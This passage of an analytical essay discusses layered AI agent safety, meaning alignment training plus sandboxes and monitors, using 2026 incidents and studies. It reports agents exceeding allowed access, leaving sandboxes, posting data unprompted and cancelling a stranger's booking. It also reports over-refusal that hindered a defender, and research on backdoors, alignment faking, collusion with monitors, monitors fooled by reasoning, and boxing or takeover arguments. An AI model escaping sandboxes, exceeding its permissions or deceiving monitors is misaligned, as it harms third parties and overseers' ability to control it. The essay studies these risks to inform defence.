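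OpenAI took a related position in an April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first confirm that the situation had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably compared with the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework.

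A conditional promise can help keep a safeguard in place rather than serve as an excuse to skip it. Suppose each developer in the race promises to pay for the safeguard as long as the other does. A developer that skips it would then get 35 instead of 55, because its rival would skip it too, so it does better by paying and getting 40. But this works only if each can quickly see what the other is doing. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which of its scenarios applies. A company may also mistake a careful rival for a careless one and lower its own standards unnecessarily.

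Critics see the change at Anthropic as a broken commitment. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider safety commitments by AI companies worthless. This goes too far, because the July policy still contains promises that others can check, such as publishing a risk report every three to six months. The rewrite is good evidence that competition can change what a company is willing to promise, even before a rival's actions force a change, but weaker evidence that Anthropic skipped any particular safeguard. Both policies concern severe or catastrophic harm, so the firm with the invoice agent can learn little from them about how well a developer guards against ordinary mistakes.

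### What companies gave up after the incidents

Companies have also accepted delays and expenses. According to OpenAI, the pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face attack lasted two weeks. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power alone for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This is a small part of L, which also includes the delays, the engineering work and any lost customers.

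In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, said it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, and it had paused its cybersecurity evaluations. Still, OpenAI was accepting a delay that Anthropic was not, much like the developer in the race that takes on a burden its rival does not.

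OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents involving its agents and federal websites. In one, agents found keys that gave access to Department of Education data, but they gathered only public information. In another, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being instructed to. OpenAI said that it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

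The direct damage in those cases was apparently small, so it cannot explain the pause by itself. OpenAI was also under pressure from lawmakers and experts, and its managers may have worried about the consequences of another incident. In the terms of the example, L had risen because an accident now threatened the company with more than the direct damage. The company may also have paused out of concern for people outside it, and outsiders cannot tell the motive from the pause alone.

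A third episode is more mixed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* notes that OpenAI promises in its policy to "halt further development" of a model with critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused a significant share of the work on Astra and let the rest continue under its strictest controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating in *Path to Astra* and announced stronger safeguards for the release.

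*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September, customers were using Astra so much that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The promise evidently affected how OpenAI developed and released the model, but it did not keep the model off the market for long. When capacity is short, a 20% overhead for monitoring matters because it uses computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers.

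Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though agreement could be hard to reach. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for shared safety standards. A summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), explains the argument that a company holding back alone can fall behind, and notes that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Developers would have to show at each new level of capability that their safeguards are adequate, but the proposal doesn't specify the first level or what would count as passing. OpenAI has an interest in making competitors take on burdens it already bears, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

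### When safety pays for itself

Many safeguards also make a product better, so the race's assumption that they only burden their owners is often wrong. Customers want an agent that follows instructions, so developers would pay for much of alignment training even if nobody worried about catastrophe. Some boundaries also make an agent more convenient to use. Anthropic's sandbox, for example, spared users most permission prompts, which gives even an operator with little concern for safety a reason to adopt it.

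A developer can also lose business if its safeguards fail. After the Hugging Face attack, the security researcher Jake Williams asked why any company would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again if the cause was a failure of control in its own testing. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, quote Williams calling it a "total loss of trust moment". He was making a prediction, and heavy demand for Astra seven weeks later suggests that customers in general did not stay away.

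The same article describes customers for whom strong safeguards were a drawback. While defending itself against OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face found that leading American models refused much of its work, because analysing an attack looks a lot like preparing one. It turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, partly because of these refusals and partly because it wanted a model it could run on its own servers. Refusals like these can reduce a developer's market share, and in this case they also hindered a victim that needed help.

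The Next Web reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for its new monitoring. The company may consider the monitoring a research cost, since much of it covers training and tests. It may also doubt that customers would pay extra for protection that mostly benefits other people.

A safeguard is therefore less likely to be skipped under competition if it helps an agent do what its buyer wants. The safeguards most at risk are those that slow the agent down, make it refuse requests the buyer considers legitimate, or mainly protect outsiders. Both groups include alignment and environmental safeguards. Training an agent to follow instructions is easy to sell, as is a sandbox that reduces interruptions. It is harder to sell training that leads an agent to abandon a task to protect a stranger, or a monitor that watches for harm to third parties.

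### Making accidents more expensive

If competition leads companies to skip a worthwhile safeguard, one remedy is to make them pay for more of the harm. Suppose a developer that skips safety has a one in ten chance of an accident that would cost it 150 and outsiders 450. Its L is 15, as in the race. If courts made it pay for the outsiders' losses too, L would rise to 60, well above the 30 at which paying for safety becomes the better choice.

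The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Such a rule would address the part of the loss that developers now have most reason to ignore. For instance, if the invoice agent attacked a supplier's website, the supplier could claim against the agent's developer even without a contract between them.

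Liability has gaps too. Victims can recover their losses only if they notice the harm and trace it to an agent, which some targets of the 2026 attacks failed to do. If outsiders recovered only a quarter of their losses, L in the example would be about 26, and skipping safety would be profitable again. A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If the developer had only 200, an accident costing 600 would bankrupt it, but L would be only 20. And if the developer had to pay for every harm, an operator would have less reason to buy a sandbox, so the law would need to make whoever left out the sandbox bear some of the loss.

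Compulsory insurance could deal with the second gap. An insurer covering the full 600 would have to charge a developer that skips safety at least 60 on average, payable before any accident. But the insurer needs to know which developers are careful. If it charged everyone the same premium, developers would pay no more for skipping safety, and the insurance would remove the incentive it was meant to create. Rare accidents are also difficult to price when there are few past cases.

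A mandatory standard addresses the other part of the problem. If both developers must pay for the safeguard, neither loses market share by doing so, and in the example both get 40 instead of 35. Kahn and Forlini describe a similar case. In June, after Amazon found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after the company had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a shared way of grading such weaknesses. Losing its best products for two weeks gives a company a strong reason to fix a safeguard, but other developers can't easily plan for a sanction that has no published rules.

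Binding rules remain limited. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces severe risks under laws in California and the European Union. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally. Peter Wallich, a policy expert formerly at AISI, told Kahn and Forlini that most regulation does not cover internal use, which is where the Hugging Face attack began. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. The week before, President Trump had said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

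Opponents also argue that safety rules can reduce competition. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said leading companies wanted complicated rules that only they could follow, which would keep younger companies out. The concern is reasonable where a safeguard has a large fixed cost, because a small company has fewer sales to spread it over. Anthropic itself suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. But an exemption based on size would also cover a small developer whose agents are as dangerous as a large one's, so regulators would do better to base exemptions on what the agents can do.

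## When do both layers fail together?

A firm with two layers of protection can reasonably expect the second to hold when the first fails, provided the two fail for unrelated reasons. If one cause can defeat both, the firm may have little more protection than a single layer would give it.

### The Swiss cheese model

Safety researchers often compare protections to slices of Swiss cheese, an image that Dung and Mai trace to the psychologist James Reason. The holes in a slice are the conditions in which that protection fails. A hazard that gets through one slice is usually stopped by the next, so an accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Nuclear operators use several layers of protection. They try to keep a plant running reliably, but they also watch for faults and keep emergency plans.

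A second layer of protection adds nothing if it has the same weaknesses as the first. These weaknesses change over time, because people create and remove them whenever they retrain a model, adjust a setting or switch off a monitor.

If alignment is one slice and the environment is the other, harm needs an attempt (A) by the agent and an environment that does not stop it (E):

P(harm) = P(A) × P(E given A).

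Alignment lowers P(A), the chance of an attempt. An attempt does not have to be deliberate, so a payment by a deceived agent counts. P(E given A) is the chance that the environment fails when the agent makes an attempt. An operator who tests a safeguard on a general sample of cases measures its overall failure rate, P(E), which can be very different from P(E given A).

### From one failure in ten to one in two

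Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the invoice agent receives 10,000 invoices it should not pay. It tries to pay 5% of them, so P(A) = 0.05. The firm's payment controls would let through 10% if the agent tried to pay all 10,000, so P(E) = 0.10. If the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of the other, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the firm makes 50 wrong payments.

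Now suppose that the failures have a correlation of 0.3. Correlation measures how closely two things go together, with 0 for no connection and 1 for a perfect match. The chance of both failures is then

P(A and E) = P(A)P(E) + 0.3 × √[P(A)(1 − P(A))P(E)(1 − P(E))]

= 0.005 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.025.

| How the failures are related | Wrong payments | Share of attempts that the controls miss |
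|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50 | 10% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | about 246 | about 49% |
| Controls fail whenever the agent does | 500 | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the firm makes about five times as many wrong payments, although neither layer has become less reliable on its own. The controls still fail one time in ten overall, but they fail about half the time when the agent misbehaves. The last row has a correlation of only 0.69, the highest possible here, because the controls also fail in 500 cases where the agent behaves well.

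A correlation like this can arise even if neither layer affects the other. Suppose 1,000 of the invoices are expert forgeries. The agent tries to pay 41% of the forgeries and 1% of the other bad invoices, while the controls would miss 55% of the forgeries and 5% of the others. The overall rates are still 5% for the agent and 10% for the controls. But the firm pays about 225 forgeries (1,000 × 0.41 × 0.55) and only four or five of the rest (9,000 × 0.01 × 0.05), or 230 in all. The forgeries are a common cause, because whatever helps them get past the agent also helps them get past the controls.

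An operator who measured each layer separately and multiplied the results would expect 50 wrong payments instead of 230. An operator who tested both layers together but without any forgeries would expect even fewer, about one for every 2,000 bad invoices.

### Many actions and many copies

Small failure rates add up over a long task. If each action has an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm over 1,000 actions is about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If 0.1% is instead the chance that the agent attempts a harmful action, and the environment stops nine attempts in ten, the chance of harm over 1,000 actions falls to about 10%. If the environment stops only half, as in the correlated example, it is about 39%.

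Independence is also a poor assumption when many firms run the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 0.1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, at least one firm is more likely than not to have one, but more than a few firms are very unlikely to. If the failures all depend on a single fault in the model, there is a 99.9% chance that no firm has a failure and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but an insurer could easily cover the independent failures and might be ruined by the shared one.

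### What alignment methods have in common

Dung and Mai use similar arithmetic to show how much independence matters. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single method that fails 1% of the time. If the ten always failed in the same cases, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

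They then examined seven alignment methods for seven conditions in which a method might fail. Besides training on human feedback, iterated amplification and Scientist AI, the methods were:

- training on AI feedback, in which a model judges the answers;
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model;
- debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge;
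- representation engineering, in which researchers find and alter the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty.

| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
|---|---|
| Alignment training carries over in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Narrow training causes broad misalignment | The same four |
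| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | The same four |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AIs collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Developers will not pay the safety tax | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |

The table leaves out three combinations that Dung and Mai consider unclear. Their summary is inconsistent with their discussion of iterated amplification, where they add that deception and collusion could also affect it.

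Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation need the fewest resources, but they share nearly all their weaknesses. All three build on the same standard way of training a model, and all three need a person or another system to judge the model's work. Using all three together therefore adds less protection than their number suggests. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. By this analysis, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly makes both fail, though nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two can be combined.

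Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a method with unusual weaknesses to one that fails less often but in the same cases as existing methods. Suppose a developer's current method fails in 10% of cases. One possible addition fails in only 5%, but the current method also fails in most of those, so both fail in 4% of all cases. Another fails in 20% of cases, but independently of the current method, so both fail in only 2%.

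This was a theoretical exercise, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. Two methods may share a weakness in theory and still fail on different occasions. But their concern has some experimental support. They cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues applied three standard training techniques to a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, and none of them removed the trigger.

Dung and Mai did not analyze monitoring, safety testing or other external protections, but they expect these to be useful additions because they differ so much from training. Applying the seven conditions to environmental safeguards suggests that some differ from training more than others. A rule that blocks payments to unlisted accounts works the same way whether the agent's training generalized poorly or the agent is pretending to be aligned. It could still fail if the agent's capabilities jump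 or if the company won't accept the safety tax. A model that reviews the agent's actions shares more weaknesses with training, because it could collude with the agent or fail to understand the agent's work. A hard boundary such as the payment rule may therefore add more protection than a reviewing model, even if the model stops more bad actions in tests.

### Causes that link the two layers

When an agent searches for gaps in the safeguards, failures in the two layers are directly linked. A safeguard that fails on 10% of a random sample of harmful actions will fail more often on actions that an agent chose because they might get through. In Abdullah X's experiment, every violation under the weaker guard happened in a scenario where the guard had a gap.

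Even simple persistence can get a harmful action past a safeguard. If a check that relies on judgment misses a harmful action 10% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that keeps trying variations has a 65% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. Claude Code refers the decision to a person after three refusals in a row, which would cut this chance to 27% if the person always refused. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, so repeating an attempt doesn't help, but an agent with enough time may find an action the rule doesn't cover.

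The same organisation often sets up both layers, so one misunderstanding can weaken both. In the evaluations that led to Anthropic's four hacking incidents, the prompt falsely stated that Claude was offline. This gave the model a reason to treat an attack as harmless, and the open connection let the attack reach real companies. In August, Anthropic attributed the three incidents it had reported by then, and the one at AISI, to poor operational security as well as misalignment.

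In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discusses other mistakes at Anthropic that each affected one layer. The company trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and it ran agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restricting them. These mistakes may have been unrelated, but a third, exposing models' written reasoning to grading during training, could have weakened both layers at once. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning whatever it goes on to do, and monitors that read the reasoning will then catch less misbehaviour.

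Tests of dangerous abilities weaken both layers on purpose: testers switch off the classifiers and tell the model to attack something. The agents at AISI also had internet access, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes as standard in the institute's cyber testing at the time. Each choice made sense for measuring ability, but together they meant that an agent told to attack had fewer barriers between it and the public than an ordinary customer's agent would have.

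A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. The monitor then makes the same mistake as the model, so both layers fail.

Hiding an agent's reasoning from monitors would not solve this, because the reasoning often reveals the agent's plan. METR (2026) reports that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they work out their plans in writing. This protection will weaken if models need less written reasoning, which Lindsey reports is beginning to happen.

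People can also link the layers by relaxing one because they trust the other. Suppose better training cuts the chance of an attempt from 5% to 0.5%, and the firm responds by removing payment controls that had stopped nine attempts in ten. The chance of harm was 5% × 10% = 0.5% before the change and is 0.5% × 100% = 0.5% after it, so the firm has saved its staff some work but is no safer. It also now depends entirely on an estimate of the agent's behaviour, and tests can get that estimate badly wrong. The reverse happens when a developer puts off alignment work because the agent runs in a sandbox.

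### Rising capability

Capability is probably the largest common cause, because it strengthens most of the others. A more capable agent is better at finding gaps in safeguards, recognising tests and giving monitors a convincing account of its actions. People also trust it with longer tasks and more access. Nobody has measured how much of the correlation between the layers comes from capability, and more capable models can also be better aligned, so the overall effect is uncertain.

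OpenAI's recent models show both effects. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures from about 54,000 simulated tasks, with 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra is also much better at hacking. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 86 of 226 security challenges, while Sol solved 34.

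If the flags measured attempts and the challenges measured the chance of getting past a safeguard, attempts would have fallen by 53% while success per attempt rose by 153%. Expected harm would then be about 19% higher (0.47 × 2.53 ≈ 1.19). The two tests measured different things, so the calculation doesn't estimate real risk, but it shows how a model can be better aligned than its predecessor without being safer.

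In December 2026, stronger evidence emerged of what such models can get past. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network that had stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

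| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No success in any attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs suggest a true success rate above about 78% under the same conditions, at the 95% confidence level. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Within eight months, models were compromising a hardened network in every run.

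The conditions favoured the models. Their cyber safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute says the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The models were also told to break in, so the test measured their success at it, not how often they would try unprompted. In September, Irregular had found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but its challenges used different systems, so both results may be right.

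A network's fixed defences therefore shouldn't be an operator's only protection against a model of this kind. The test did not show how well these defences would work alongside people and monitors looking for an intruder.

### Safe because they could not do much harm

Limited capability acts as another layer of protection. If an agent attempts something harmful and its surroundings don't stop it, it still fails if the task is too hard for it. Suppose both layers fail with probability 0.025, as in the correlated example, and the agent then succeeds one time in a hundred. The chance of harm is 0.00025. If a later model succeeds half the time, the chance rises to 0.0125, fifty times as high, even though the company hasn't changed its training or safeguards.

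This is close to how METR saw Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

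The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it did neither. That makes the criticism more credible, because a company has little reason to approve criticism harsher than the evidence supports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats failures of the two layers as connected. It rates catastrophic harm as "likely to be mitigated" when it comes from misalignment that the company knows about or that appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated when it comes from unknown misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour. Anthropic considers severe misalignment of this second kind very unlikely, but its ratings imply that its other protections would be least dependable when alignment had failed most completely. The report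 also says that capabilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow.

If risk is low mainly because a model's capabilities are limited, somebody has to know when those limits no longer hold, and this is becoming harder to establish. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's capabilities from the results. METR judged, partly from trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

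METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A company that plans to strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches a certain level could therefore start too late. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) argues more broadly about both layers that it is hard to limit the risk confidently even over a few months, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the alignment tests meant to measure it.

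### Can anyone contain a much smarter system?

According to an old argument about AI, systems will eventually become capable enough to defeat the environmental layer altogether. People want to confine a powerful system to a box because they cannot be sure of its motives. But a system in a perfectly sealed box is useless, so they leave it some way to affect the world, if only by answering questions. Through that opening it can reach only less intelligent minds, including the people who read its answers, and things that such minds made. A much smarter system will find a weakness in these that its keepers never thought of. P(E given A) in the formula then approaches 1, and safety depends entirely on whether the system makes an attempt.

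Drawing on Bostrom, Dung and Mai suggest that this could happen without hacking if a superintelligent chatbot manipulated people into giving it access to more tools. They also doubt that people could supervise such a system by judging its arguments, just as a gorilla could not reliably judge a debate between two humans. An approval prompt would do little to stop an agent that understood the clerk far better than the clerk understood it.

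*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in May and were attacking other companies by July. Those events show that agents can already cross boundaries their developers thought secure. They are weaker evidence for the boxing argument, which concerns systems that even the best operators could not stop. Ordinary monitoring had detected these agents weeks before the attack and people decided to carry on, so better-organised operators could have stopped them.

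The usual reply is that defenders get smarter tools too, but at least for a time, the tool they had was behind the strongest potential attacker. When OpenAI announced in August that Astra might have reached its critical level in cybersecurity, it argued that defenders could use such models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploited them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that days later the company offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused fewer security tasks, after many had complained that leading models often refused to help them. But Sol is the model that never solved the institute's network, and OpenAI was already testing Astra.

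Defenders can work on their systems before the agent arrives, but the agent needs only one gap that they missed. Suppose an AI tool has a 99% chance of finding and fixing each gap, independently of the others. In an environment with 100 gaps, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten gaps, it is about 10%. A small sandbox with one narrow connection is therefore much easier to secure than a company's whole network. Using AI to fix gaps in advance works best for agents that need little access, and less well for the agents people most want to use, which need more.

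The reply also assumes that defenders can trust their tools. If the agent they want to contain is the most capable model available, the best AI for finding gaps in the firm's environmental safeguards is a copy of that model. A well-aligned copy would be a great help, but a misaligned one might have a reason to leave a gap unreported. The safeguards would then depend on the same alignment they were supposed to back up.

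## How should the two layers be combined?

Almost nobody argues for using only one layer. People disagree about which one to rely on when money and attention are limited, and the answer depends partly on whether they train agents or only run them.

### The case for starting with the environment

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of this case in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that whether a text does harm often depends on information the model doesn't have. A model that drafts a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a brochure or malicious software, so training cannot teach it to refuse only the harmful requests. The recipient's email system can at least scan the attachment. The essay was mainly about people misusing models, but an agent also lacks context, as when the invoice agent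 cannot look inside the warehouse.

Security engineers go further. Microsoft's principle is that if the environment permits something, the agent will eventually do it, "intentionally, maliciously, or by accident". Microsoft's own agent once had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the picture to a free text-recognition service it found on the public internet. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network allowed it. The picture was a test image, but it could just as easily have contained a customer's data.

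How long "eventually" takes depends on how often the agent does something disastrous. If an agent handles 100 tasks a day and causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, the firm can expect one after about 100 days. If the rate is one in ten million, the expected wait is about 270 years, which most firms would accept. Good alignment can therefore make the expected wait very long, provided that the rate stays the same when attackers turn up or the work changes.

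Even then, training does little to limit the damage when an agent fails. Anthropic divides the risk from its agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage has grown with the agents' access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that its agents routinely had enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access it would have refused outright a year earlier.

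The 2026 incidents give this side some support. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the Hugging Face attack more a story about containment than about an attacker, and argued that the security fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, found that in most of the cases it listed, the agent had used network access that somebody had given it, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox.

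One of the coalition's cases also shows a limit of the argument. A consumer's agent, running on Claude, cancelled a stranger's gym reservation without being asked to. The gym's booking system did not check whether the agent had any right to cancel other people's bookings. A sandbox around the agent would not have helped, because the agent had to reach the booking system to do its job. The gym could have prevented the harm with an ordinary permission check, but the agent's owner could not add one, so the main protection on the owner's side was the agent's own restraint.

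### The case for starting with alignment

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI described monitoring, alignment and security measures as three safeguards that reinforce each other. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that a developer should use all three but objects to treating them as equally important. He thinks alignment is the one that matters, and that the other two exist to reveal when it has failed and to limit the damage. He accuses OpenAI of seeing misalignment as a practical engineering problem and warns against work that only postpones the symptoms.

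He argues that if a company needs its security measures to work, it already has a misaligned model, and that the measures will stop working as models improve. He also writes that monitors usually fail early and for some stupid reason, and that telling people to stop making stupid mistakes won't help, because they won't stop.

Relying on monitors may also make a model worse. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what OpenAI does when it catches an agent hacking during training. If it just discards that attempt, training may favour agents that fool the monitor. OpenAI's Micah Carroll answered that many details still needed work and that the company was trying to be careful.

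Commentators disagree less about the present than their rhetoric suggests. Mowshowitz concedes that monitoring alone could have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and would have been the simplest way to do so. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon listed weaknesses of monitoring, such as downtime, false alarms that wear people out, and models that collude with their monitors, and concluded that only alignment will work in the end. But roon agreed with David Manheim's reply that monitoring can be a critical part of the approach without being a cure-all, and that planning and documentation can reduce the more mundane failures.

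The alignment-first argument is hard to answer as a warning about systems that could outwit anyone overseeing them. It is less useful for deciding what to do this year, because nobody can yet confirm that a model is as aligned as the argument requires. Even a developer who fully accepted the argument would need monitors to find out whether the training had worked. The firm with the invoice agent cannot retrain the model. It can choose which model to use, what to tell it and whether to let it stop, but its other decisions are about the environment.

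### Why one layer is hard to perfect

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) notes that in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that was the only connection their sandbox permitted. OpenAI had followed security engineers' advice to leave a single opening, but the software behind it was complicated and had flaws nobody knew about. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, it left unrepaired an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

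McKerchar could fairly call the second fact a lapse in the fundamentals that a better-run team would have avoided. Mowshowitz could reply, just as fairly, that some team will always have such a lapse. Both arguments are reasons to have a second layer.

Government research also suggests that sandboxes need continual attention. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concludes that leading models can reliably exploit common mistakes in sandbox setup, and can do significantly better when given more tokens. The institute expects this ability to grow, and has published its test so that others can keep checking their own sandboxes.

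### Siren, a test with the boundary already broken

An operator needs to know what an agent will do if a boundary fails. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic built to test this. The evaluation gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task.

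In the test described in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic combined 26 weakened sandboxes with various tasks and temptations to make more than 1,700 fixed scenarios. The temptation was a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet. Some prompts mentioned a deadline or the consequences of failure, but none told the model it could leave. Anthropic tested six Claude models without the safeguards of released products. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), it ran the weakened sandboxes inside a second, hardened one so that no real system was at risk.

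The scoring separates reaching outside the sandbox from "misaligned use", which means using outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The four newest models, Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three in the 5.5 series, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. 杨 reports that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers suspect that training on respecting boundaries played a part.

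The results for Mythos 5.1 show the risk of relying on any one test. In Anthropic's earlier recreation of its hacking incidents, the model never tried to leave its sandbox during ordinary programming and data tasks. But in Siren, it got out and misused what it found in about one scenario in eight.

Anthropic then tried three remedies. The first was to name the type of sandbox in the system prompt and list six rules, one of which was to stop and say so if the task needed something the model had not been given. The second was a tool the model could use to report a weakness in the sandbox instead of exploiting it or abandoning the task. The third was auto mode, the action classifier in Claude Code. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) gives the figure for the classifier alone, which comes from replaying recorded runs.

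| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated rules | Models reached outside 68% to 96% less often |
| Reporting tool | Rate of reaching outside fell by 7 to 33 percentage points |
| Action classifier, in replays | Blocked 96% to 100% of misaligned-use cases |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0% to 3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use was 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5 |

With the stated rules alone, the four newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. This is a large effect for a few sentences, but the rules work only on a model disposed to follow them, and the reporting tool also depends on the model being disposed to use it. If training had failed completely, only the classifier would still offer some protection.

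The figures allow a rough check on whether these remedies fail together. The weakest results reported for any model were a 68% reduction in misaligned use from the rules and a 96% block rate from the classifier. If Mythos 5 had those results and the two remedies failed independently, its rate of misaligned use would be 25.8% × 0.32 × 0.04, or about 0.33%. The measured rate was 0.1%, or about two scenarios, so there is no sign of a correlation strong enough to undo the benefit of a second layer.

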